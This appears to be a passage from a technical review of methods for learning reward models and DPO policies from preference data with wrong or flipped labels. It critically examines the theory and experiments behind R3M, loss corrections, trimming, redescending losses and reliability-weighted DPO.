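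No estimator can improve on the factor o/n for every comparison graph. In the earlier example of a rarely compared item, where M was 2, any method had a worst-case squared error of at least 4o/n. The new bound at M = 2 is about 152o/n, which is roughly 38 times larger but has the same rate. Fitting shifts cannot improve the rate unless we assume more about how the comparisons are spread.

When the data are well spread, ordinary fitting can do better than this. *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems* (Chinot, 2019) studies estimators that minimise a convex loss whose slope never exceeds a constant K. If an adversary corrupts o of the n labels, the error is at most the clean-data error plus A·K·o/n. A comes from a local Bernstein condition, which roughly requires the expected loss to rise with the squared error near the best fit. The bound is on the unsquared error, so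 the outliers add a term of order (o/n)² to the squared error, as in linear regression with well-spread covariates.

The logistic loss, which plain maximum likelihood uses for preferences, is convex and has K = 1. Chinot presents results for Huber's estimator and for kernel methods rather than for preference data, so they apply here by analogy. In both settings, a loss with a limited slope already resists a few wrong labels.

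### What happens at a smaller penalty

The proof allows λ to be slightly below 1, because it only needs λ to be at least as large as the steepest slope that can occur. Under the two bounds, this slope is at most σ(M + C), which is 0.88 for M = C = 1. But the shifts vanish as soon as λ reaches σ(M), which is 0.73, because τ then equals −M and no fitted margin can be lower than −M. Every penalty that the bounds justify in advance therefore gives maximum likelihood again.

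When λ is below σ(M), some shifts can be non-zero, but the rate does not hold even for clean data. As we saw for logistic regression, at λ = 0.75 a pair with a true difference of 2 gets a fitted difference of 2.18, however many honest labels we collect. With M = 3, for example, the score constraint does not prevent this. The squared error stays near 0.03 as n grows, whereas a bound of order (o + d)/n would go to zero, since this example has no outliers and one free score.

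The same happens for any fixed λ between one half and σ(M), whenever a true difference lies strictly between log(λ/(1 − λ)) and M. Smaller values of λ distort close contests as well. In the setting of the theorem, R3M with a fixed λ therefore either fits no shifts or can have an error that more clean data will not remove. A different theorem might still show that the shifts help when wrong labels are common enough to outweigh this bias, but it would have to compare the two errors instead of relying on a vanishing rate.

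The method itself is still usable as a loss with a capped slope. To see what the cap does, suppose we have unlimited data on a single pair whose true difference is 5, and a random 1% of the labels are flipped.

| λ | Fitted difference, clean labels | Fitted difference, 1% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shifts) | 5.00 | 4.08 |
| 0.75 | 5.28 | 4.36 |
| 0.5 | 5.69 | 4.77 |
| 0.1 | 7.30 | 6.39 |

The flips lower the fitted difference by about 0.92 in every row. The cap leaves this effect in place and adds an error in the opposite direction, which happens to bring the estimate closer to 5 at λ = 0.75 and λ = 0.5. The effect of the flips can't be removed with a single pair, because a flipped label looks exactly like a genuine upset.

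The cap can reduce the effect of flipped labels slightly more when comparisons share parameters, as they do in a reward model. Suppose that the reward is a coefficient b times one feature, that the true b is 1, and that the two responses differ in this feature by 1 in half of the comparisons and by 5 in the other half. If 5% of the labels in the second half are flipped, maximum likelihood gives b = 0.63 and the capped loss with λ = 0.75 gives 0.69. With clean labels they give 1 and 1.02, so the flips lower the estimate by 0.37 without the cap and by 0.33 with it. The comparisons in the first half help because they keep their full influence on the estimate, while the cap reduces the influence of the flipped labels by a quarter.

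## What the experiments show

R3M's theorem describes maximum likelihood without shifts, so any evidence that the shifts help must come from experiments. Bukharin and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and on a language model. They always chose λ below the theorem's value of 1, so some shifts could be non-zero.

### Simulated robots

HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper are three robots in PyBullet, a physics simulator. The simulator defines a true reward, so a program can stand in for the human annotator. It compares two short stretches of a robot's movement and prefers the one with the higher true reward, apart from some deliberate noise. A small neural network learns a reward from these labels, and reinforcement learning trains the robot to earn it. The noise takes three forms:

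- In the stochastic model, the program prefers the first stretch with probability σ(difference/T), where the temperature T is 1, 2 or 3.
- In the myopic model, it gives the last step full weight and multiplies the weight by 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for each step further back. At 0.3, the last of the 16 steps carries 70% of the total weight.
- In the irrational model, it reverses the clearest preferences in each batch of 64 comparisons: 4, 8 or 16 of them.

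This gives 27 settings. Bukharin and colleagues ran each with ten random seeds and compared R3M with the ordinary logistic loss. They divided the return (total true reward) of each robot trained from labels by the return of a robot trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two did equally well. R3M had the higher average in 26 of the 27 settings. The table gives averages and standard deviations for eight of them, including the one where R3M had the lower average.

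| Robot | Noise | Logistic loss | R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Stochastic, T = 1 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 0.97 ± 0.07 |
| Ant | Stochastic, T = 2 | 0.67 ± 0.34 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| Hopper | Stochastic, T = 2 | 0.41 ± 0.23 | 0.65 ± 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah | Myopic, 0.3 | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.11 |
| Hopper | Myopic, 0.7 | 0.16 ± 0.24 | 0.38 ± 0.33 |
| HalfCheetah | Irrational, 4 of 64 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.07 |
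| Ant | Irrational, 8 of 64 | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.82 ± 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah | Irrational, 16 of 64 | 0.09 ± 0.25 | 0.21 ± 0.29 |

The spreads overlap in every row, but this does not rule out a real difference, because an average over ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. Still, R3M's lead exceeds two standard errors in only three of the eight rows.

The 26 wins are more convincing than any single row, although some of them may come from tuning. For HalfCheetah and Ant, Bukharin and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for the baseline. They tried 81 combinations for R3M, because they also tested nine values of λ in each setting, and for each method they picked the combination with the highest return. If all combinations were equally good, the best of 81 averages would still beat the best of nine by about one standard error, which is 0.03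 when single runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.09 when it is 0.3. R3M with λ = 0.9 is also nearly the same as the baseline, since only labels with a fitted probability below 10% get a shift, so R3M should rarely do worse than the baseline after a wide search. Someone with real human labels couldn't tune this way, because they wouldn't have the true return.

The chosen λ was below 0.5 in 15 of the 27 settings, including seven where it was 0.1. Below 0.5, even labels that the model agrees with can get shifts, so any gains R3M made in these settings did not come from singling out a few bad labels.

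The noise is often not sparse either. With T = 1, the stochastic model is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. With T = 2 or 3, it is the Bradley-Terry model with all rewards divided by 2 or 3, which does not change which behaviour is best. So these data contain no corrupt labels, and maximum likelihood is the right method for them. Yet R3M's leads of 0.18 and 0.24 on these data are among the largest in the table. The reason may be that a capped slope makes training steadier, especially for Hopper, where these runs used batches of only eight comparisons. The myopic labels all follow one wrong rule, so a model can learn the rule instead of treating the errors as outliers.

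The irrational model comes closest to the problem that R3M is meant to solve. R3M leads by an average of 0.05 across the model's nine settings. Even in this model, the share of wrong labels stays at 6%, 12.5% or 25% however much data the program produces, whereas the theorem assumes that this share shrinks as the data grows.

Bukharin and colleagues also report that labels with positive shifts were wrong much more often than labels without, and conclude that R3M identifies outliers. But a positive shift only means that the label's margin is below a threshold. Sorting labels by an ordinary reward model's margins might find the wrong ones just as well, and they did not test this.

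### Llama-2 on dialogue and summarisation

For the language experiments, Bukharin and colleagues used the DPO version of R3M on Llama-2 7B, a model from 2023. They tested it on single-turn dialogue, using comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), and on summarising Reddit posts, using OpenAI's comparisons. They left the labels unchanged to find out whether popular datasets already contain enough errors for a robust method to help.

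Another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, compared each trained model's response with the starting model's on 800 test prompts per task. It judged each pair in both orders, and a response had to win both times to count as a win. The paper reports win rates and a "winning score", from which we can work out the losses, and the remaining comparisons are ties.

| Method | Dialogue: wins | Dialogue: losses | Summaries: wins | Summaries: losses |
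|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.88% | 11.2% | 57.71% | 9.0% |
| SLiC-HF | 62.25% | 11.5% | 58.38% | 10.9% |
| Data filtering | 55.13% | 20.2% | 62.63% | 10.5% |
| R3M-DPO | 64.13% | 11.5% | 62.13% | 11.1% |

SLiC-HF is another way to train on preferences. Data filtering trains a DPO model, discards the comparisons that this model does not clearly agree with, and trains again on the rest. This takes twice the computation. Data filtering did slightly better than R3M on summaries and much worse on dialogue.

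On dialogue, R3M's lead over DPO was 34 prompts out of 800, or 4.25 percentage points. On summaries, R3M won 4.4 points more often than DPO but also lost 2.1 points more often. If we treat the two methods' results as independent samples, the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so both leads are a little under two standard errors. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because both methods answered the same prompts. R3M's lead over SLiC-HF on dialogue is less than one standard error. The paper calls R3M's advantage significant but doesn't report how much results varied across training runs. In another test with randomly flipped labels, R3M stayed ahead of DPO at every flip rate, and its lead on summaries grew.

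After training, 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels had non-zero shifts. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that both datasets contain noisy preferences and that the summaries may contain more. But the shares also depend on λ, and the researchers searched different values of λ for the two tasks. With λ = 0.75, for example, honest upsets between responses whose rewards differ by 2 also get shifts.

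As a check, they asked Claude 3 whether it agreed with the labels, and it agreed less often with labels that had shifts. This is weak evidence that those labels were mistakes, because a person with an unusual but honest preference will also disagree with Claude more often than most people do. Claude also judged the final responses, so if R3M reduces the influence of labels that Claude disagrees with, Claude should rate the resulting model's responses higher whether or not those labels were wrong.

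### Tests on newer models

As of October 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of R3M, and most later comparisons leave it out. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, discuss its sparsity assumption but compare their own method only with DPO and four other alternatives. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) does not include R3M among its 14 denoising baselines. Luo and colleagues call R3M the method structurally closest to their own and object to the bias of its ℓ1 penalty. Their simulations include logistic regression with ℓ1-penalised shifts, which is R3M with a linear reward, but this is not a test on a language model.

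In newer work, Xu and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect ordinary training. They flipped labels according to features of the responses, such as length, so the errors followed a pattern. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with plain DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings. When the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, accuracy on clean test comparisons fell from 74% to 65%, and the win rate against the starting model fell from 63% to 56%.

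On a smaller model, Pythia-1B, flipping 10% of the labels in a cleaned-up version of HH-RLHF lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but the win rate fell from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, the same model's win rate was 67% with no flips, 56% with 20% and 64% with 40%. This pattern is hard to explain by the labels alone, so win rates from an AI judge are evidently a noisy measure.

Random flips seem to do less harm to reward models. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels were flipped, across several datasets and model sizes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) made half of the training labels arbitrary and still got scores of 0.757 and 0.629 on two standard reward-model benchmarks, which it describes as a moderate decline. This is roughly like flipping a quarter of the labels, since half of the arbitrary ones are right by chance.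 In contrast, *PaTaRM* (2025) found that the best performance of a Bradley-Terry reward model already fell steadily at flip rates of 10–20%.

*PaTaRM* also reports that the Bradley-Terry model dropped to chance when 50% of the labels were flipped, while its own method did much better. Labels with half flipped at random contain no information about which response is better, so a method that still beats chance must be using information already in the language model.

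### Smaller margins, similar accuracy

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured both accuracy and margins. He trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), on the 160,800 comparisons of HH-RLHF after randomly swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. He averaged the margins over 8,552 unchanged test comparisons. From a curve fitted to the results, he estimates that the average margin halves at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and at 32.6% for Gemma.

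Accuracy fell much more slowly. For DeBERTa, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%. A developer who looks only at accuracy could easily miss a 10% error rate. But the drop at 30% is about a quarter of the drop at 50%, where the labels are pure noise, so the phrase "virtually unchanged" in Wu's abstract is too strong.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts most of this pattern. Random flips at a rate ε below one half leave the better response with the majority of labels, so the fitted difference keeps the correct sign. Its size is at most 1 − 2ε times the true size. With unlimited data and 16.3% flips, a true difference of 2 becomes 1.13, and one of 2.7 falls to about half its size. By the same formula, every margin should have halved by 25% flips, so Gemma's halving point of 32.6% must have another cause. Wu trained for only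 one pass through the data, and a model that has not yet fitted its labels closely has a smaller margin for flips to reduce.

Small margins matter less if we only want to choose the best of several responses, since that depends on the order of the scores. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the response that each corrupted reward model scored highest for each prompt, and rescored it with the model trained on unchanged labels. The gain from this selection shrank as the swap rate rose, from 0.335 with no swaps to zero at 50%. But the corrupted models' own scores for the selected responses rose with the number of responses to choose from, even for the model trained on pure noise, whose scores followed response length.

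Wu's most surprising result came from swapping 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the largest margins or on those with the smallest. Swapping labels on the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the clear pairs left it mostly intact. In a linear model we would expect the opposite, which is why Yang and colleagues flipped the clearest labels in their simulations. Flipping the clearest labels also ruined returns on HalfCheetah. Wu suggests that reward models learn mostly from close pairs, but he does not explain which model's margins he used to sort the pairs. If the result holds up, it is a problem for sparse-outlier estimators, which have the most trouble recognising wrong labels on close pairs.

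### How many labels are wrong

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* shows why counting reversed labels is a poor way to measure damage. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores, and smaller models learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. In one version of the experiment the higher score always won, and in the other the labels were drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed the 33.6% already mentioned.

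The study then let each trained model choose among n responses, with n as large as 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward it reached. In both versions, this reward was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √(log n). The fit was slightly worse with random labels, with an R² of about 0.95 to 0.96 instead of 0.99. The models therefore improved in much the same way even with a third of the labels reversed. These reversals occurred by chance rather than through corruption, mostly between nearly equal responses.

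Estimates for human labels vary widely. Bukharin and colleagues gave shifts to 1.2% of the labels in HH-RLHF, while Wu puts the noise in the same dataset at 10–15%. Wu's figure rests on the finding that researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of the comparisons. Like the agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors, that number fits almost any error rate:

- If every comparison has a right answer and the researchers always know it, 37% of the labels are wrong.
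- If researchers and annotators make independent mistakes equally often, about 25% are wrong.
- If both answer honestly according to the Bradley-Terry model and the responses differ by 1.1, none are wrong.

Indirect evidence suggests that the true figure is above zero. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that reward models were less certain on HH-RLHF than on other datasets, which it attributes to noisier labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that a language model did better when its reward model was trained only on a subset of reliable pairs than on the full dataset. Both results could also arise if annotators answered honestly but the responses they compared were close in quality.

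Wu also had 50 online annotators each judge 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected response as the annotator's choice and asked them to justify it. The annotators failed to notice 91% of these swaps. Their original choices matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. The experiment suggests that annotators would rarely catch a recording error themselves, though it doesn't measure how often real labels get swapped.

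Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, far too many for a method that assumes sparse errors.

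## When a fixed share of labels is wrong

The theorem for R3M guarantees a vanishing error only if the share of wrong labels, o/n, goes to zero. A constant share is more realistic, because new annotators will probably be about as careful as earlier ones.

If an adversary controls a fixed share of the labels, no method can make the error vanish, as in the earlier example of two normal distributions. So a guarantee for this case must either allow some error to remain or assume limits on how the labels go wrong.

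### What one label can reveal

The most direct remedy would be to find the wrong labels and reverse them. But even if we know the true scores, the lower bound of Luo and colleagues limits how well this can work with one label per pair. If a label has a 50% chance of being reversed, the best test for reversal errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|), where m is the score difference. This is 12% when the difference is 2.

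When flips are rarer, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes flags a label only if its probability under the true scores is below the flip rate. At a flip rate of 10%, the two items' scores must differ by more than 2.2. If no pair differs by that much, the rule flags nothing and misses every flip.

Finding every flip is much harder than finding most of them. With 100,000 labels, the expected number of mistakes is about 11,900 if every difference is 2, about 670 if every difference is 5, and about one if every difference is log n, or 11.5, where n is the number of labels. Luo and colleagues prove that we can recover all flips, with probability tending to one, if every difference is at least slightly larger than log n. But if a fixed share of the comparisons have differences below some constant, the probability of recovering every flip tends to zero for any method. With 1,000 comparisons at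 a difference of 5, that probability is about 0.1%.

This conflicts with the score bound M in the earlier theorems. To estimate a large score difference, we need many upsets in the data, but to identify every flip we need less than one, because an upset looks the same as a flipped label. So when scores are bounded, we can estimate them but can't detect some of the flips.

### Several labels for the same pair

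Repeated annotation can ease this conflict, but how much depends on what made the labels wrong. Suppose a processing fault swapped the two responses, so that every annotator's label for that pair is backwards. With several labels for the pair, we can go by the majority. At a difference of 2, the error rate falls from 12% with one label to 3.9% with three and 1.4% with five. With 21 labels it is below 1 in 100,000, about the same as with one label at a difference of 11.5. For a close pair with a difference of 0.5, the same accuracy requires about 300 labels.

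If annotators make mistakes independently instead, and we know the scores, we can't use a pair's other labels to judge whether a particular one is wrong. In practice we don't know the scores, and repeated labels help by measuring a pair's win share directly. However, a win share of 80% fits both a score difference of 1.4 with no flips and a difference of 2 with 10% flips. To tell these apart, we need to know who gave each label, because a careless annotator also disagrees with colleagues on clear pairs. Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, uses this information to give each annotator a separate reliability.

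The cost is coverage. A budget of 100,000 labels covers 100,000 pairs once or fewer than 5,000 pairs 21 times.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If flips are random and we know their rate ε, we don't have to find them. Write ℓ(m) for the ordinary loss −log σ(m). Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)]/(1 − 2ε).

If the clean label has margin m, the recorded one has margin m with probability 1 − ε and −m with probability ε. Averaging the corrected loss over these two cases cancels the ℓ(−m) terms and leaves ℓ(m). The corrected loss therefore equals the clean-data loss on average, for any reward model.

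Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the formula simplifies to

−log σ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.1 the second term is −0.125m, which adds a pull of 0.125 in the direction of each label. This strengthens the pull of wrong labels too, but they are in the minority, so the net effect undoes the shrinkage that random flips cause.

The extra pull never fades as m grows, so the corrected loss falls without limit, and a model that can fit every label will push all its margins towards infinity. This makes bounded scores more important than before. Chowdhury and colleagues assume bounded scores, and their error bound contains the factor 1/γ, where γ is again the smallest curvature. This factor is about 150 if margins can reach 5. For neural networks, the bound also has a term that more data will not remove.

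The assumed flip rate also affects the estimate. Suppose a pair's true difference is 2 and we correct for 10% flips. With unlimited data, the fitted difference is 3.7 if no labels are flipped and 1.3 if 20% are. Overestimating the flip rate can therefore cause a larger error than underestimating it.

In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, after randomly flipping 40% of the labels, the kind of error their method assumes. Another model scored the sentiment of the reviews. After 1,000 training steps, plain DPO reached an average reward of 0.88 and the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Applying the same correction to a reward model, then using reinforcement learning, raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94.

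*When Human Preferences Flip* proposes FA-DPO, which lets the flip probability vary between comparisons and models it by logistic regression on their features. According to Luo and colleagues, FA-DPO is consistent only if this model of the flips is correct. That is hard to check, for the same reason that a win share of 80% has two explanations. If annotators wrongly favour long responses, a reward that increases with length may fit the labels as well as a model in which length causes flips.

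### Discarding the labels that fit worst

Trimming requires no assumption about where the flips fall. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) let an adversary inspect the data and then change both the recorded behaviour and the labels in a share ε of the comparisons. They assume a linear reward and a known ε, filter the covariates, and then fit the reward using the trimmed likelihood of Awasthi and colleagues. They use the fitted reward to derive a policy, a rule for choosing actions. In two of their three methods, they judge policies by the lowest plausible reward, as Zhu and colleagues do.

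Their guarantees concern how much reward the final policy loses compared with a good target policy. The loss depends on how well the data cover the possible behaviours:

| Coverage condition | Order of the loss in ε | At ε = 1% | Comparisons needed for 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compared features vary in every direction | Nearly ε | 0.09 | At least 100,000 |
| They vary wherever the target policy's features do | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 100 billion |
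| The same, and the data cover the target policy's average features well | √ε | 0.10 | 100 million |

The figures describe the behaviour of a single step and leave out constants and all other factors. The rate in the first row is "nearly" ε because it includes a factor that grows slowly as ε falls. At ε = 1% this factor is about 8.5, so the advantage over √ε is small. None of these errors vanishes with more data, as we would expect with an adversary.

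Mandal and colleagues also assume bounded rewards. In the first row, the loss grows exponentially with the maximum length of the feature vectors, and in the second it contains a factor of 1/γ. They tested the methods only in preliminary simulations on a grid world and leave language models to future work.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to language models in *ROPO*. They give each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, fix the sum of the weights at a share 1 − ρ of the data, and minimise the weighted loss over the weights and the model together. They prove that the best weights are all 0 or 1, so this amounts to discarding the share ρ of labels with the highest loss.

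They combine this with a second loss, because DPO's own loss separates wrong labels from right ones poorly. Up to a constant factor, they minimise

−log σ(m) + ασ(−m), with α = 14 in the main experiments.

The second term is robust to random flips, even when their rate is unknown. Since σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, flips at a rate ε change its average to (1 − 2ε)σ(−m) + ε, which has its minimum in the same place. But minimizing this term alone pushes the model toward certainty, so it would fit a preference of 51 to 49 as 100 to 0. A model with bounded parameters, which ROPO's theorems assume, can only approach that fit.

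Liang and colleagues prove that their alternating algorithm converges, but not that it converges to the right scores. They tested it on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped at random. On Reddit summaries with Mistral, DPO's win rate against the reference summaries fell from 63% without added flips to 50% with 40% flipped, while ROPO's fell from 79% to 76%. ROPO already led by 16 points without added flips, so much of its advantage must come from something else. It might handle errors already in the data better, or it might benefit from the extra responses it generates for prompts whose labels it discards.

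In the paper's breakdown for Mistral on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and filtering added another 1.7 points. This suggests that the loss contributed more than the filtering, although the paper calls filtering the most effective part of the method. The paper acknowledges that the share to discard is fixed in advance, at 20%, so the method can discard too much or too little.

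### Losses that ignore strong contradictions

Another approach is to choose a loss under which a label loses influence as the model contradicts it more strongly. Statisticians call such losses redescending, and hard thresholding and Tukey's bisquare have the same property in linear regression. The exact likelihood for random flips is one example:

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

This loss never exceeds −log ε, or 2.3 at ε = 0.1, because a label that looks impossible under the scores may have been flipped. The table compares how strongly a single label affects the reward under several losses.

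| Loss | m = 2 | m = −2 | m = −5 | m = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Capped slope, λ = 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Corrected for ε = 0.1 | 0.24 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Exact likelihood, ε = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |

The corrected loss and the exact likelihood both assume that labels are flipped at random, and both give the right scores with unlimited data. But the corrected loss gives a lot of influence to labels that strongly contradict the fitted scores, while the exact likelihood gives them little. The exact likelihood is therefore safer if the flips are not random, because a cluster of extreme errors has little effect on the fit. However, it is non-convex, so the fit can stop at a poor local optimum.

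*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) presents Hölder-DPO, which gets a redescending loss in a different way. Ordinary DPO minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data and the model's predictions, and this divergence is very sensitive to contamination. Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with the Hölder divergence, a broader family that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence and two robust alternatives. They prove that the resulting estimate has a redescending influence function, and they use the method to identify wrong labels.

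An influence function measures the effect of infinitesimal contamination, so the result doesn't give an error rate for 10% or 20% wrong labels. The result also describes what happens as the contradiction becomes extreme. But if scores are bounded, contradictions are bounded too, and a flipped label on a close pair keeps most of its influence.

### Reliability weights

Trimming and redescending losses can at best ignore a wrong label. Luo and colleagues propose a method, RW-DPO, that can also reverse it. They give each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and set

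P(recorded label) = wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m).

At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At w = ½ the label has no influence, and at w = 0 the model reverses it. If m = −3, the label has probability 5% at w = 1 and 95% at w = 0.

As with shifts, a free weight for each comparison could fit any data, so departures from w = 1 must be penalized. Luo and colleagues penalize u = −log w, which is zero for a trusted label. The penalty is λu − u²/(2a) until it reaches its maximum of aλ²/2 at u = aλ, and it is constant after that. It starts with slope λ, like an ℓ1 penalty, which keeps most weights at exactly 1. Because it then levels off, it avoids the ℓ1 bias, and the penalty is finite even at w = 0, where u is infinite. Reversing a label with a negative margin m lowers its loss by exactly |m|, which exceeds the penalty when |m| is large enough.

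The algorithm starts from an ordinary DPO fit and alternates between updating the weights and refitting the model. For the weights, it divides each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation. Without this step, a fixed threshold would flag more and more labels as training enlarges the margins. Let z be the result. If z is above −c, where c is a chosen cut, the label keeps its full weight. Below −c, the first update gives

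w = (1 − e^(−c))/(1 − e^(−|z|)).

The penalty's slope is then smaller at lower weights, so a weight that has fallen can fall further. The second tuning constant is the weight at which the penalty levels off. Suppose it is 0.3 and c = 1. The weight of a label with z = −3 falls through 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.24 to zero if its margin doesn't change. The weight of a label with z = −1.5 settles at about 0.71. Reversal begins at z = −1.87.

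### A growing signal and a good start

Luo and colleagues prove that this estimator is consistent even if a fixed share of the labels is wrong. The theorem covers score differences that are linear in a fixed number of features, with a true coefficient vector of length κ. It assumes the following:

- The feature differences are independent draws from one continuous distribution and have bounded length.
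- κ grows faster than log n, but is at most n.
- Few comparisons are close calls: the share whose score difference is within bκ of zero is at most proportional to b.
- A coefficient vector that points in another direction gets the order of the items wrong in a share of comparisons at least proportional to the angle between the two.
- Each label is either honest or exactly reversed. Which ones are reversed may depend on the features but not on the honest labels.
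- The cut c goes to zero as n grows.
- The angle between the starting fit and the true coefficient vector also goes to zero.

Each refit must also reach a low enough loss. Under these conditions, the direction of the fitted coefficients converges to the true direction, and the average error of the weights goes to zero. If neither wrong nor right labels are too rare, the share of wrong labels that the method misses and the share of right labels that it flags also go to zero.

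The theorem gets around the detection limit because its signal grows with n. As n increases, the score differences must grow past log n for all but a vanishing share of comparisons, so that honest upsets disappear except in close calls. With 100,000 labels and κ at ten times log n, a comparison half a unit from the boundary has a score difference of 58, whereas a difference of 1.6 was enough to reproduce the agreement rate of InstructGPT's contractors. Collecting more labels also doesn't increase the score differences in a real dataset. The theorem describes the opposite limit from the theorems with a fixed score bound M, so no sequence of datasets can satisfy the assumptions of both.

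The result concerns only the direction of the coefficient vector. The vector's length, which determines the predicted probabilities, depends on how often people prefer the worse of two items that are close in quality. In those comparisons, the method can't distinguish flipped labels from real preferences for the worse item. The direction is enough to rank responses but not to estimate how strongly people prefer one to another.

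The last assumption, the good start, excludes the harmful flips that no method could correct. Suppose there are two features, spread evenly in all directions, and a wrong coefficient vector lies 36 degrees from the true one. The two vectors disagree on 20% of the labels. If somebody reverses exactly those labels, the data look, apart from close calls, as if the wrong vector were true and no label had been reversed. DPO then moves towards the wrong vector, and RW-DPO stays near it. For random flips and symmetric features, Luo and colleagues expect DPO to provide a good enough start, but they do not prove it.

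The theorem covers only a fixed number of rounds, and its error bound more than triples with each round, so it does not show that further rounds help. It also requires a much smaller cut than Luo and colleagues used in any reported experiment. A second result covers some larger cuts, including c = 1 with a penalty that levels off at 0.3, if the algorithm repeats the weight update until the weights settle. Neither result covers the settings Luo and colleagues used for their language model, where the penalty levels off only at 0.005. With those settings no weight can fall below about 0.54, so the method reduces the influence of suspicious labels but never reverses a label.

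### Tests of the weights

RW-DPO comes from a preprint of October 2026, and so far only its authors have tested it against other methods. Their simulations used 2,000 or 8,000 pairwise comparisons with 10 or 50 features. They chose every method's tuning constants using comparisons with clean labels, which a developer with real data would not have. The table below gives the length of the error in β divided by the length of β. The last two columns come from a separate test in which only pairs with a score difference of at least 3.5 had wrong labels.

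| Method | Error, 10–40% random flips | Error, no flips | Flips found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (DPO) | 0.632 | 0.162 | – | – |
| Corrected loss | 0.406 | 0.445 | – | – |
| Exact likelihood | 0.385 | 0.311 | – | – |
| Trimmed likelihood | 0.410 | 0.722 | 94% | 95% |
| ℓ1 shifts | 0.393 | 0.466 | 99% | 19% |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.178 | 95% | 91% |

RW-DPO has the lowest error when labels are flipped, but the robust methods all have similar errors. They improve on logistic regression almost entirely by estimating the length of β more accurately. Under random flips, the angle between the fitted and true β was about 22 degrees for every method, including plain logistic regression.

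Some rival methods had large errors when no labels were flipped, probably because of the values that Luo and colleagues allowed in tuning. The corrected loss with ε = 0 and the ℓ1 shifts with λ = 1 are both identical to logistic regression, so a search that included these values should have given an error close to 0.162. The low precision of the ℓ1 shifts probably comes from counting every non-zero shift as a flag, even the small ones that a low λ gives to labels that match the model's predictions. Simple trimming identified clear-cut flips about as well as RW-DPO.

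The effect of the starting direction became visible when flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference and the features had skewed distributions. With 10% flips, RW-DPO reduced the angle from about 16 degrees to 14. With 40% flips, every method was off by about 58 degrees or more.

For the language model test, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, with some labels flipped at random. They used a reward model to compare the responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels, so a 50% win rate means the two are equally good. They averaged the results over three training runs.

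| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Corrected loss, true rate given | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, mixes each label with its reverse using a fixed formula based on the margin. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both kept their win rates as flips increased, and both beat DPO even without added flips.

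RW-DPO and PLC-DPO probably did not get their higher win rates by finding the wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others, so when 10% of labels were flipped, only about a quarter of its flags were right. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on wrong labels no more often than chance, yet its win rates were about the same as RW-DPO's. Both methods also predicted clean preferences less accurately than plain DPO. When 30% of labels were flipped, they were right on about 61% of the test comparisons, and DPO was right on 65%. Their higher win rates may come from softening the training signal in general, which would help with or without wrong labels.
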